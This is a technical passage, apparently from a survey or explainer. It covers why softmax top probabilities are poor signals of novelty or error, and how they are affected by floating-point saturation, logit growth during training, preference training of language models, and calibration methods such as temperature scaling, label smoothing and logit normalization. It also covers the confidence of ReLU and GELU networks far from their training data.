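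A standard derivation shows exactly where the information about density disappears. Suppose the feature vectors of each class k follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_k, and that all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, so that their clouds have the same shape and orientation. Let π_k be the share of inputs that belong to class k. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the joint density is:

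log p(z, k) = −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + log π_k

The first term is the same for every class. Bayes' rule divides the joint density for one class by the sum over all classes, so this term cancels, as does the constant. What remains is a softmax with the following weights and biases, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also gives:

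w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k

b_k = −½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + log π_k

The canceled term, −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, makes the density fall toward zero far from the data. Without it, the logits are linear and can grow without limit.

In the simplest case, the classes are equally common and have the same variance σ² in every direction. The log ratio of two posteriors is then the signed distance to the boundary times the distance between the two means, divided by σ². *Dynamics to decision* (2026) derives this for evenly spaced means. The result has the same form as the two-class formula, but here the steepness depends on how well the data separate.

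### A correct posterior at an absurd input

If a single feature x is Gaussian with unit variance in each of two equally common classes, with mean −1 in the first and +1 in the second, the exact posterior of the second class is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). This formula involves no training, so a badly fitted network can't explain its values.

| x | Exact top probability | Density of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
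| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ | 5×10⁻¹⁹ |

The point x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean. The density of the class at +1 is about 10⁻¹⁸ there, and the overall density is half that. The top probability is still almost exactly 1. This is the correct posterior, because if one of the two classes produced a value of 10, it was almost certainly the class at +1. The density of the other class is about 500 million times smaller there.

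In this example, the top probability ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order for detecting anomalies. Density is highest at x = 0, where confidence is lowest, and as x moves away from zero in either direction, density falls and confidence rises. If the unfamiliar inputs were all at x = 10, nearly every familiar input would have a lower top probability than they did, and the AUROC would be close to 0, much worse than guessing. This happens even though the probabilities are perfectly calibrated for inputs from the two classes.

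To reject x = 10, a detector needs an assumption about what else might produce such an input. Suppose one input in 1,000 comes from some other source, whose values are spread evenly over a range of 100 units. This source contributes a density of 0.00001 throughout that range. The probability that an input belongs to one of the two known classes is then 0.99996 at x = 1 and about 5×10⁻¹⁴ at x = 10. The softmax output is the same with or without the other source.

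The correct class probabilities are undefined for an input that could never occur. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that p(k | x) is p(x, k) divided by p(x), and p(x) is zero for such an input. A trained softmax still outputs probabilities for it, but the data do not determine what they should be.

They tested this with networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes deliberately ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. They measured the entropy of the softmax output instead of the top probability. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. It separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values on the clothing were arbitrary, and networks trained on the same data could give the same picture low, medium or high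 entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted a density to the feature vectors. The density separated digits from clothing, but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. It separated digits from clothing only in a network regularized to keep different features for different inputs; in two older designs without this constraint, the two overlapped. When they trained on larger subsets of the digits, the estimated density rose while the entropy stayed roughly the same, as we would expect if density reflects how much data lies nearby and entropy reflects how ambiguous the label is.

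*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) of classifiers that can abstain, distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection, which the survey traces to work from 1958 and 1970, means abstaining where the label is unclear. Novelty rejection, which some papers call distance rejection, means abstaining on inputs too different from the training examples. According to the survey, a rejector that uses the classifier's output makes ambiguity rejection possible, whereas one that works separately from the classifier typically handles only novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the top probability as its rejection score and notes that ambiguous inputs commonly lie close to the decision boundary. A threshold on the top probability is therefore a natural rule for rejecting ambiguous inputs, but it catches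 novel inputs only when their feature vectors happen to fall near a boundary.

### The part of the logits that the softmax discards

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as subtracting 10 from the "cat", "dog" and "horse" logits did. The overall level of the logits therefore has no effect on the output.

For the two Gaussian classes, a network with logits x and −x outputs 10 and −10 at x = 10. Another network might keep the shared term −x²/2 and output −40 and −60. The gap is 20 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. As inputs become rarer, however, the largest logit rises in the first network and falls in the second. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax output, so it is the same for both networks.

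Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use this spare degree of freedom to represent the density of the input. They treat exp(ℓ_k) as proportional to the joint density of the input and class k. Summing over the classes then gives a quantity proportional to p(x), and dividing exp(ℓ_k) by this sum gives the ordinary softmax. Shifting all the logits for an input by the same amount therefore changes the density assigned to that input. To make the level of the logits meaningful, they supplemented ordinary training with a second objective that trains the network to model the inputs themselves.

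Some detection scores use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, even in ordinary classifiers. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two images with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998 but energy scores of 32.5 and 14.1. The network misclassified the second image.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of any number above about 88 is too large to represent. Standard programs therefore rely on the same invariance and subtract the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyzed the rounding errors and found that this subtraction does not reduce accuracy.

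### When the probability rounds to exactly 1

The top probability is always below 1 in exact arithmetic, but in a computer, rounding often makes it exactly 1. After the subtraction, the winning class contributes exactly 1 to the denominator, and the program adds exp(−m) to it. The next 32-bit number above 1 is about 1.2×10⁻⁷ larger, and the computer rounds away any addition smaller than half that step. Once m exceeds about 16.6, exp(−m) is that small, so the denominator and the top probability are both exactly 1. Barron and colleagues put the threshold at about 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and at 36.7 for 64-bit numbers.

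On the ray through class 1's wedge, 32-bit arithmetic gives a top probability of exactly 1 at every point beyond r ≈ 5.8. Barron and colleagues give an example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, which are the logits at r = 6 with 3 subtracted from each. The true probability is about 1 − 3×10⁻⁸, but the standard functions in JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, return a log-probability of 0. They are mainly concerned with training, where the same rounding sets the loss and part of its gradient to zero.

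The top probability can't rank inputs for which it rounds to 1, because they all tie, whatever their margins. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018), a study of adversarial examples, proves more generally that with limited precision, once the largest output has rounded to 1, raising its logit further has no effect.

Jaeger and colleagues measured the cost for error detection. They computed the top probability at three levels of precision for a ViT and for a convolutional network (CNN), an older type of image network, both on CIFAR-10:

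| Network | Precision | Outputs affected by rounding | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16-bit | 92.2% | 0.693 |
| ViT | 32-bit | 81.8% | 0.859 |
| ViT | 64-bit | 1.9% | 0.949 |
| CNN | 16-bit | 41.5% | 0.920 |
| CNN | 32-bit | 1.5% | 0.937 |
| CNN | 64-bit | 0.0% | 0.937 |

The ViT is more accurate (98.8% against 94.4%) and has larger margins, so it loses more to saturation. Its AUROC drops by 0.09 in the default 32-bit setting, although its predictions are the same. Comparing the scores without accounting for this would make the top probability look worse than it is. However, Pearce and colleagues found no loss from saturation in detecting unfamiliar images with a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and an average AUROC loss of 0.003 with a pretrained one.

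Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. Pearce and colleagues divide the logits by 10 when saturation is a problem and then use the entropy. Inputs can also be ranked by the combined margin m, which gives the same order as the top probability would in exact arithmetic. The margin must be computed directly from the logits, because it cannot be recovered from a probability that has rounded to 1.

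Sigmoid outputs have the same weakness. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025), which concerns ranking search results, recommends converting 16-bit logits to 32 bits before applying the sigmoid, so that fewer results tie. Its claim that different 16-bit logits then always receive different scores is false for large logits. For example, 17 and 18 are distinct in 16-bit arithmetic, but the 32-bit sigmoid of each is exactly 1.

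## How training pushes the top probability too high

The expected cross-entropy loss, which is the average over every input the data source could produce, is lowest when a network outputs the true class probabilities. But training minimizes the loss on a finite set of examples, and large networks can often classify all of them correctly. Once a network does, scaling up its logits always lowers the training loss, so training keeps pushing the top probability toward 1.

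### Why the loss has no finite minimum

A training set is separable if some choice of weights and biases gives the true class the largest logit for every example. Multiplying those weights and biases by a positive number s multiplies every gap between logits by s. The loss on an example with true class y is then:

log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−s(ℓ_y − ℓ_j)))

Every gap ℓ_y − ℓ_j is positive, so the loss falls toward zero as s grows but never reaches it. No finite weights are therefore optimal. A single misclassified training example would make the best s finite, because that example's loss eventually grows in proportion to s.

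To see the effect on confidence, suppose the classifier with three weight vectors 120° apart has one training example per class, at distance 1 from the origin in the middle of its class's wedge. A test image of class 2 has the feature vector (0.67, 0.58). The classifier gets this image wrong because the point lies in class 1's wedge. Class 1's logit there exceeds the other two by 1 and 3.

| Scale s | Top probability, training examples | Training loss | Top probability, test image | Test loss |
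|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.095 | 0.705 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.879 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| 8 | 1 − 8×10⁻¹¹ | 8×10⁻¹¹ | 0.9997 | 8.00 |

Scaling does not move the boundaries, so the predicted classes stay the same. Near-certain probabilities match the classifier's accuracy on the training examples, all of which it gets right, but they are too high for new images, because it gets some of those wrong.

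### How the weights grow during training

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does when there is no minimum to reach. For almost every separable dataset, the weights of a linear classifier after t steps are:

w_k(t) = ŵ_k · log t + ρ_k(t)

The remainder ρ_k(t) stays bounded, so the first term eventually dominates. The vectors ŵ_k are the shortest weights that put the score of each training example's true class at least 1 above the score of every other class. They define the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundaries are as far as possible from the closest training examples.

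The gaps grow logarithmically because of the shape of the loss. An example's gradient shrinks like exp(−gap) as its gap grows, so the smallest gaps grow at a rate of roughly exp(−gap) and reach about log t after t steps. Doubling the number of steps adds only log 2 ≈ 0.69 to them. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit much more slowly, like 1/log t. Late in training, the weights mostly get longer while their direction slowly improves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, contrasts this with linear regression, where finite weights can fit the training data exactly.

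If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation image wrong, the validation loss must eventually rise like log t. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization and saw this happen:

| Passes through the data | Length of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
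| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The network classified more accurately even as its probabilities got worse. Soudry and colleagues advise using validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop training, which helps accuracy but favors overconfident networks.

The theorem covers a deep network's last layer only if the features stop changing and are separable. The direction the weights approach also depends on the training algorithm. In one of the paper's examples, the optimizer Adam did not approach the maximum-margin direction. The growth in scale is more general, since any method that drives the loss toward zero must make the gaps between logits grow without limit.

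### Calibration of image classifiers

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by top probability and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 51 are right, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 26 are right. The differences are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The ECE depends on the choice of bins and does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

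In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were much worse calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but clearly overconfident. When they varied one design choice at a time, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose with depth, width and batch normalization, which standardizes the values inside a network during training. The ECE fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

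*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* does not claim to show causes, but most of these results fit the logit growth explanation. A larger network can more easily separate its training set, and weight decay discourages logit growth by penalizing large weights. In one CIFAR-100 run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

Later results are more mixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer designs such as ViTs were accurate and well calibrated. Using a measure that doesn't require bins, *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) also found that a ViT had a lower calibration error than a ResNet on ImageNet.

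Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks with extensive pretraining (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet. They found that the newer networks were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their top probabilities implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%.

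| Network | Data | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (Guo and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-110 (Guo and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152 (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ViT (Hekler and colleagues) | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt (Hekler and colleagues) | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% |

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they suspect the training methods more than the architectures. Networks normally become more overconfident as images get more corrupted. The newer networks started out underconfident, so this shift at first canceled out their underconfidence and lowered their ECE. When the researchers fine-tuned the same designs on skin images, the ECE instead rose with the error rate.

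In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared 420 networks on eight datasets and also found that classifiers they fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those they trained from scratch. Plain cross-entropy training can still leave large calibration errors. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports an ECE of 7.3% for a network trained this way on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and 11.1% on a version in which some classes have far fewer examples than others.

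### Language models before and after preference training

A language model's pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss, with the next token as the class. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) describes strong evidence that pretrained models, also called base models, typically have well-calibrated next-token probabilities. For example, the probabilities a base model gives to the letters A to D on a multiple-choice question often match each answer's chance of being right.

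Their explanation is that miscalibration leaves an easy way to lower the loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss on new text, and pretraining should already have made such a simple change. The argument depends on the loss on new text. A network that fits its training set perfectly can keep lowering its training loss while its loss on new data rises, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Pretraining text is also far from separable, because many passages can continue in several ways.

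Preference training changes the objective. Developers show people pairs of replies and train the model to favor the preferred ones, either through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or through direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, DPO minimizes:

−log σ(β · (log r(y_w) − log r(y_l)))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, β is a constant, and r is the reply's probability divided by its probability before DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that this objective concerns only the relative preference between replies, not how often each should occur, and pushes the model toward overconfidence. The formula has the same form as the loss for a two-class classifier. If the model can rank every pair correctly, widening the gaps always lowers the loss, and again there is no finite minimum.

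Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured the result on multiple-choice questions. They took the probabilities of the four answer letters, rescaled them to add to 1, and calculated the ECE for four open models after preference training. They also tried three repairs, fitted on 3,000 questions and tested on 2,000 others:

| Model | ECE after preference training | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Fine-tuning on correct answers |
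|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B (DPO) | 19.5% | 11.3% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna-7B (RLHF) | 14.2% | 6.0% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B (DPO) | 15.6% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 20.1% | 8.0% | 18.7% | 6.5% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the errors to preference collapse, in which a model favors one reply more strongly than people do. On multiple-choice questions, the model puts nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct letters mostly fixed this. A more thorough version, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised Tulu's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.0%, even with a penalty for miscalibration.

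These figures are not typical of all models with preference training. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, and they found the official Llama-3.1-8B decently calibrated. All four models are also small by 2026 standards. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, but they measured confidence differently. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models with instruction training were not reliably calibrated.

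Researchers were still working on the problem in August 2026, when *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* proposed adjusting a model and its calibration together after preference training.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the scale of the logits after training. It keeps the network fixed and chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a calibration set, labeled examples that the network did not train on. Training uses the same loss, but the network normally misclassifies some of the calibration examples, so making the logits ever larger does not keep lowering the loss.

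Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 4 on every calibration image, so its top probability is always 0.982, but it classifies only 90% of the images correctly. If we divide the logits by a temperature T, the loss is lowest when the top probability is 0.9. This requires 4/T = log 9 ≈ 2.197, so T is about 1.82.

There is no such shortcut when margins vary, but the best T is still easy to find. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. At the best T, the average loss on the calibration set equals the average loss expected if the labels followed the network's probabilities.

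Temperature scaling fails if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Dividing the logits by a smaller temperature T then always lowers the loss, as larger logits do in training, so T goes to zero. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1 when the calibration set is small. With that limit, the method can't make a network more confident, so it couldn't correct an underconfident one such as ConvNeXt, which needs a T below 1.

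In Guo and colleagues' image classifiers, tuning a single parameter, the temperature, removed most of the miscalibration. More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the calibration set and raised the ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 25.5%.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the predicted class. But temperature scaling can't identify doubtful predictions if their logits look the same as those of the other predictions. In the example with a margin of 4, the network might be right on 98% of the daytime images and 82% of the nighttime ones. If the two kinds are equally common, T is still 1.82, and every image still gets a top probability of 0.9.

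With three or more classes, two inputs can swap places in the confidence ranking, because the temperature changes how much each rival class counts:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.9951 |
| (2.6, 0, −10) | 0.931 | 0.9945 |

The first input has the larger margin but two equally strong competing classes, while the second has only one strong competing class. At T = 1, the extra competing class matters more than the larger margin. Lowering T makes the margin matter more, and the order of the two inputs reverses at T ≈ 0.58. As T approaches zero, the ranking approaches the order of the logit margins. At very high temperatures, it approaches the order of the gaps between the largest logit and the mean logit.

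Temperature scaling doesn't give the network any information about unfamiliar inputs. As Akhavan Attar and colleagues note, such inputs can still receive confident outputs afterward, and far from the data, no fixed temperature prevents this. Even for known classes, a temperature fitted on clean images may not suit corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues found that such a temperature raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest.

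Roschewitz and colleagues got better results on shifted data when they added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten images already there. This sometimes worsened calibration on ordinary test images, which is to be expected because a single temperature that lowers confidence on shifted images also lowers it on ordinary ones.

### Label smoothing

Another approach is to change the training loss so that it no longer keeps falling as the logits grow without limit. Label smoothing does this by lowering the target for the true class from 1 to 1 − λ + λ/K and raising the target for every other class from 0 to λ/K, where K is the number of classes and λ is the smoothing strength.

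Roschewitz and colleagues used λ = 0.05. With ten classes, this makes the targets 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. The loss on an example is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.955/0.005) ≈ 5.25. If this gap doubles, the loss rises from 0.28 to 0.47, whereas the ordinary cross-entropy loss would fall.

Label smoothing had little effect on most of the language models that Xiao and colleagues tested. In the image study by Roschewitz and colleagues, it worked consistently only when combined with entropy regularization, which penalizes concentrated probabilities. Before any correction such as temperature scaling, the combination had the lowest ECE on shifted data for seven of the eight datasets, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Accuracy was similar for all the losses. After temperature scaling or a similar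 correction, however, none of the modified losses consistently beat plain cross-entropy.

Label smoothing can also make a network underconfident. With K classes and smoothing weight λ, if the true probability of a class is π, the smoothed loss is lowest when the network outputs (1 − λ)π + λ/K for that class. With ten classes and λ = 0.05, a class with a true probability of 1 gets 0.955, and one with a true probability of 0.7 gets 0.67. With 1,000 classes and λ = 0.1, a class with a true probability of 1 gets only 0.90. Hekler and colleagues list this kind of regularization among the possible causes of underconfidence in newer networks.

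These ideal outputs keep the same order as the true probabilities, so smoothing would not harm error detection in a perfectly fitted network. Real networks can lose useful differences between easy and hard training images, because the loss pulls both toward the same logit gap. Smoothing limits the top probability only where there are training examples, which is a danger for OOD detection. In the ten-class case, an unfamiliar image whose top logit is 8 higher than each of the others gets a top probability of 0.997, higher than that of any perfectly fitted training image.

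### Logit normalization

Logit normalization removes the benefit of larger logits more directly. During training, it divides the vector of logits by its own length, ‖ℓ‖, and by a constant τ before the softmax:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k/(τ‖ℓ‖)) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/(τ‖ℓ‖))

Doubling all the logits also doubles ‖ℓ‖, so the loss stays the same, and training can lower it only by changing the direction of the logit vector. The loss is lowest when the true class's normalized logit exceeds each of the others by √(K/(K−1))/τ. With ten classes and τ = 0.2, this gap is 5.27 and the top probability is 0.956, almost the same limit as with label smoothing at λ = 0.05.

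If the normalization stays in place after training, the limit applies to every input, familiar or not, but the score loses any information in the length of the logit vector. In the three-class example, all points on the ray through the middle of class 1's wedge get the same top probability, even those close to the origin, where the ordinary softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. If short logit vectors indicate difficult or unfamiliar inputs, this makes errors and OOD inputs harder to detect. Using the original logits after training restores the information but removes the limit, so the top probability can again approach 1.

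*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) is a related design that normalizes the features instead of the logits. It also uses one learned prototype vector per class and temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, Ray and Srivastava report an ECE of 1.0%, compared with 4.4% to 10.2% for established methods, and an AUROC of 0.802 for OOD detection. Based on ablation tests, they attribute these results to the temperature and the deep feature extractor, so the low ECE is not clear evidence that normalization itself improves calibration.

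## Confidence far from the training data in ReLU networks

Training controls the logits only where there are training examples. Farther away, their behavior depends on the architecture, and in a ReLU network the gaps between logits almost always keep growing with distance. The top probability then approaches 1 in nearly every direction, no matter how well calibrated the network is on inputs like its training data.

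### A network made of affine pieces

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, depending on whether its weighted sum is positive, and the ReLU simply multiplies that sum by 1 or 0. With these factors fixed, the layers combine into one matrix V and one vector a:

f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the list of K logits. Row v_k of the matrix V and entry a_k of the vector a act as the weights and bias of class k, applied directly to the input x instead of the feature vector z. An input that activates a different set of units can have a different V and a.

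For inputs that share an on–off pattern, the sum inside each hidden unit is an affine function of x, and the unit's state determines the sign of that function. With N hidden units, these inputs therefore form an intersection of N half-spaces, which is a convex polytope called a linear region. There are at most 2^N patterns, so the number of linear regions is finite. Linear regions differ from decision regions, since the network may predict several classes within one linear region or the same class across many.

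The network with the diamond-shaped boundary has four units, ReLU(x_1), ReLU(−x_1), ReLU(x_2) and ReLU(−x_2), whose outputs add up to |x_1| + |x_2|. Its linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane. Suppose the logit is always 0 for class A and |x_1| + |x_2| − 1 for class B. The rows of V are then (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the upper right quadrant, and (0, 0) and (−1, 1) in the upper left.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) notes that this description also covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLUs, and average and max pooling. The description covers batch normalization too, because a trained network applies it as a fixed affine map.

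### Why the top probability tends to 1

Hein and colleagues proved that when we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters a linear region that it never leaves. The points αx lie on a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it cannot come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one.

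In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes i and j is:

ℓ_i − ℓ_j = α(v_i − v_j)·x + (a_i − a_j)

If class i has the largest value of v_k·x, its lead over every other class grows linearly with α, so the constants become negligible and its softmax probability tends to 1.

The result holds for almost every x. Two classes can tie for the largest v_k·x only if x lies on one of finitely many hyperplanes, and a randomly chosen direction lies on one of these with probability zero.

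In the diamond example, the input (0.3, 0.1) starts out in class A:

| Factor α | Logit of B minus logit of A | Prediction | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | A | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1 | B | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3 | B | 0.95 |
| 20 | 7 | B | 0.999 |
| 100 | 39 | B | 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ |

The class predicted far from the training data can differ from the class of the original input. In this example, class A has a bounded decision region, so it cannot be the predicted class far from the data.

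The proof works for a ray from any starting point, not only the origin. For example, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) measures confidence along rays that start at CIFAR-100 images and follow a random noise direction.

The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any linear region. If two rows are identical, the gap between those two classes' logits is constant throughout the region. Suppose a network has one unit, ReLU(x_1), and its logits are 0 for class A and ReLU(x_1) − 1 for class B. When x_1 is negative, the unit is off, so both rows are zero and the top probability is 0.73 however far away the input is. The theorem's conclusion therefore fails for half of all directions. Hein and colleagues find such a coincidence hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, and they know of no way to enforce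 it in training. The proof needs the condition only in unbounded regions, and only for the rows that give the largest logit.

Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by T only makes the gaps between them grow T times more slowly. The top probability still tends to 1, and it reaches any high level roughly T times farther out. Rejecting inputs whose top probability is below a threshold also fails, because that probability eventually passes any threshold below 1. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This claim is too strong if the output includes the logits, because a program could flag logits much larger than any seen in training.

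### How far away is far enough

To find out how much scaling this takes, Hein and colleagues generated images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest factor α that gave a top probability of 99.9%. They always found one. The median over 10,000 trials was often small:

| Trained on | Median α for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
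| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to bounded inputs such as images, whose pixel values here must lie between 0 and 1. Most of the scaled noise lies outside this range, so they projected the scaled images back into it, which sets every value above 1 to 1. The last column of the table shows that nearly all the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

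These networks are confidently wrong on some valid images, but those images are unusual. Scaling by a factor of 8.1 and then clipping sets every pixel value above 0.12 to maximum brightness, which is about 88% of the values in uniform noise. The experiment does not show how the networks respond to unfamiliar photographs, and Pearce and colleagues consider scaling an unrepresentative test.

The theorem is more directly relevant to tables of measurements, where a column may have no natural upper limit. If someone enters a weight in grams where the network expects kilograms, the value is 1,000 times too large. But the theorem describes what happens when all the features are scaled, and this error changes only one.

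### One extreme feature, ensembles and other scores

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies the case where a single feature d grows. The first half of the proof still applies because the input again follows a straight line into a final linear region. In that region, the logit of class k changes at a constant rate v_kd, the entry of V for class k and feature d.

Ulmer and Cinà's 2021 version assumes that V has no zero entries in the last region, so each logit strictly rises or falls with every feature, a property they call strict monotonicity. The class probabilities then approach fixed values as a feature grows. If the entries for that feature also differ between classes, one class's probability tends to 1. The assumption can fail where a decision boundary runs parallel to an axis. In one of their two-dimensional examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero entry.

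They extended the result to groups of networks, such as ensembles of separately trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with different units randomly switched off. Besides the top probability, they considered three scores:

- the variance of each class's probability across the networks, averaged over the classes
- the entropy of the average prediction
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and measures how much the networks disagree

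All of these converge to fixed values, so they eventually stop responding to the distance from the training data.

However, a fixed value can still indicate high uncertainty. Suppose two networks in an ensemble each become certain of a class far from the training data. If they agree on the class, the entropy and the mutual information are both 0. If they disagree, the average prediction is 0.5 for each class and both scores equal log 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two classes, so the ensemble would correctly flag the input. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out detection by disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee that the networks will disagree.

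The 2020 preprint made the stronger claim that all four scores reach perfect certainty. It assumed that the true class probabilities strictly rise or fall with a feature, as the risk of mortgage default does with debt. The published version claims only that the scores converge. Its plots for two crescent-shaped classes show large open areas of constant uncertainty for an ordinary ensemble, but this is less pronounced for an ensemble whose training encourages the networks to differ.

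### GELU and other smooth activations

Many current networks, including most transformers, use smooth functions instead of the ReLU. A common one is the GELU, which multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The GELU is nearly t for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones, but it has no sharp corner, so a network that uses it has no linear regions. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to the GELU.

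Hein and colleagues' theorem extends to networks that use GELU instead of ReLU, as long as they have no normalization or attention. GELU(t) never differs from ReLU(t) by more than 0.17, so replacing every ReLU with a GELU changes each of the first layer's outputs by at most that amount. The next layer's weights can enlarge the difference only by a fixed factor, and its activations add at most another 0.17. After a finite number of layers, the two networks' logits therefore differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the input. If the gaps between logits grow without limit in the ReLU network, they also do so in the GELU network. The same holds for SiLU, another common smooth activation, which stays within 0.28 of ReLU.

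Measurements support this. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 GELU networks with one input to fit x² between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 networks grew without limit on both sides of that range. In the other network, all the units had positive input weights, so they all switched off on the left and the output leveled out, much as in the ReLU(x_1) example. These networks predict a number rather than a class, so the experiment tests output growth but not confidence.

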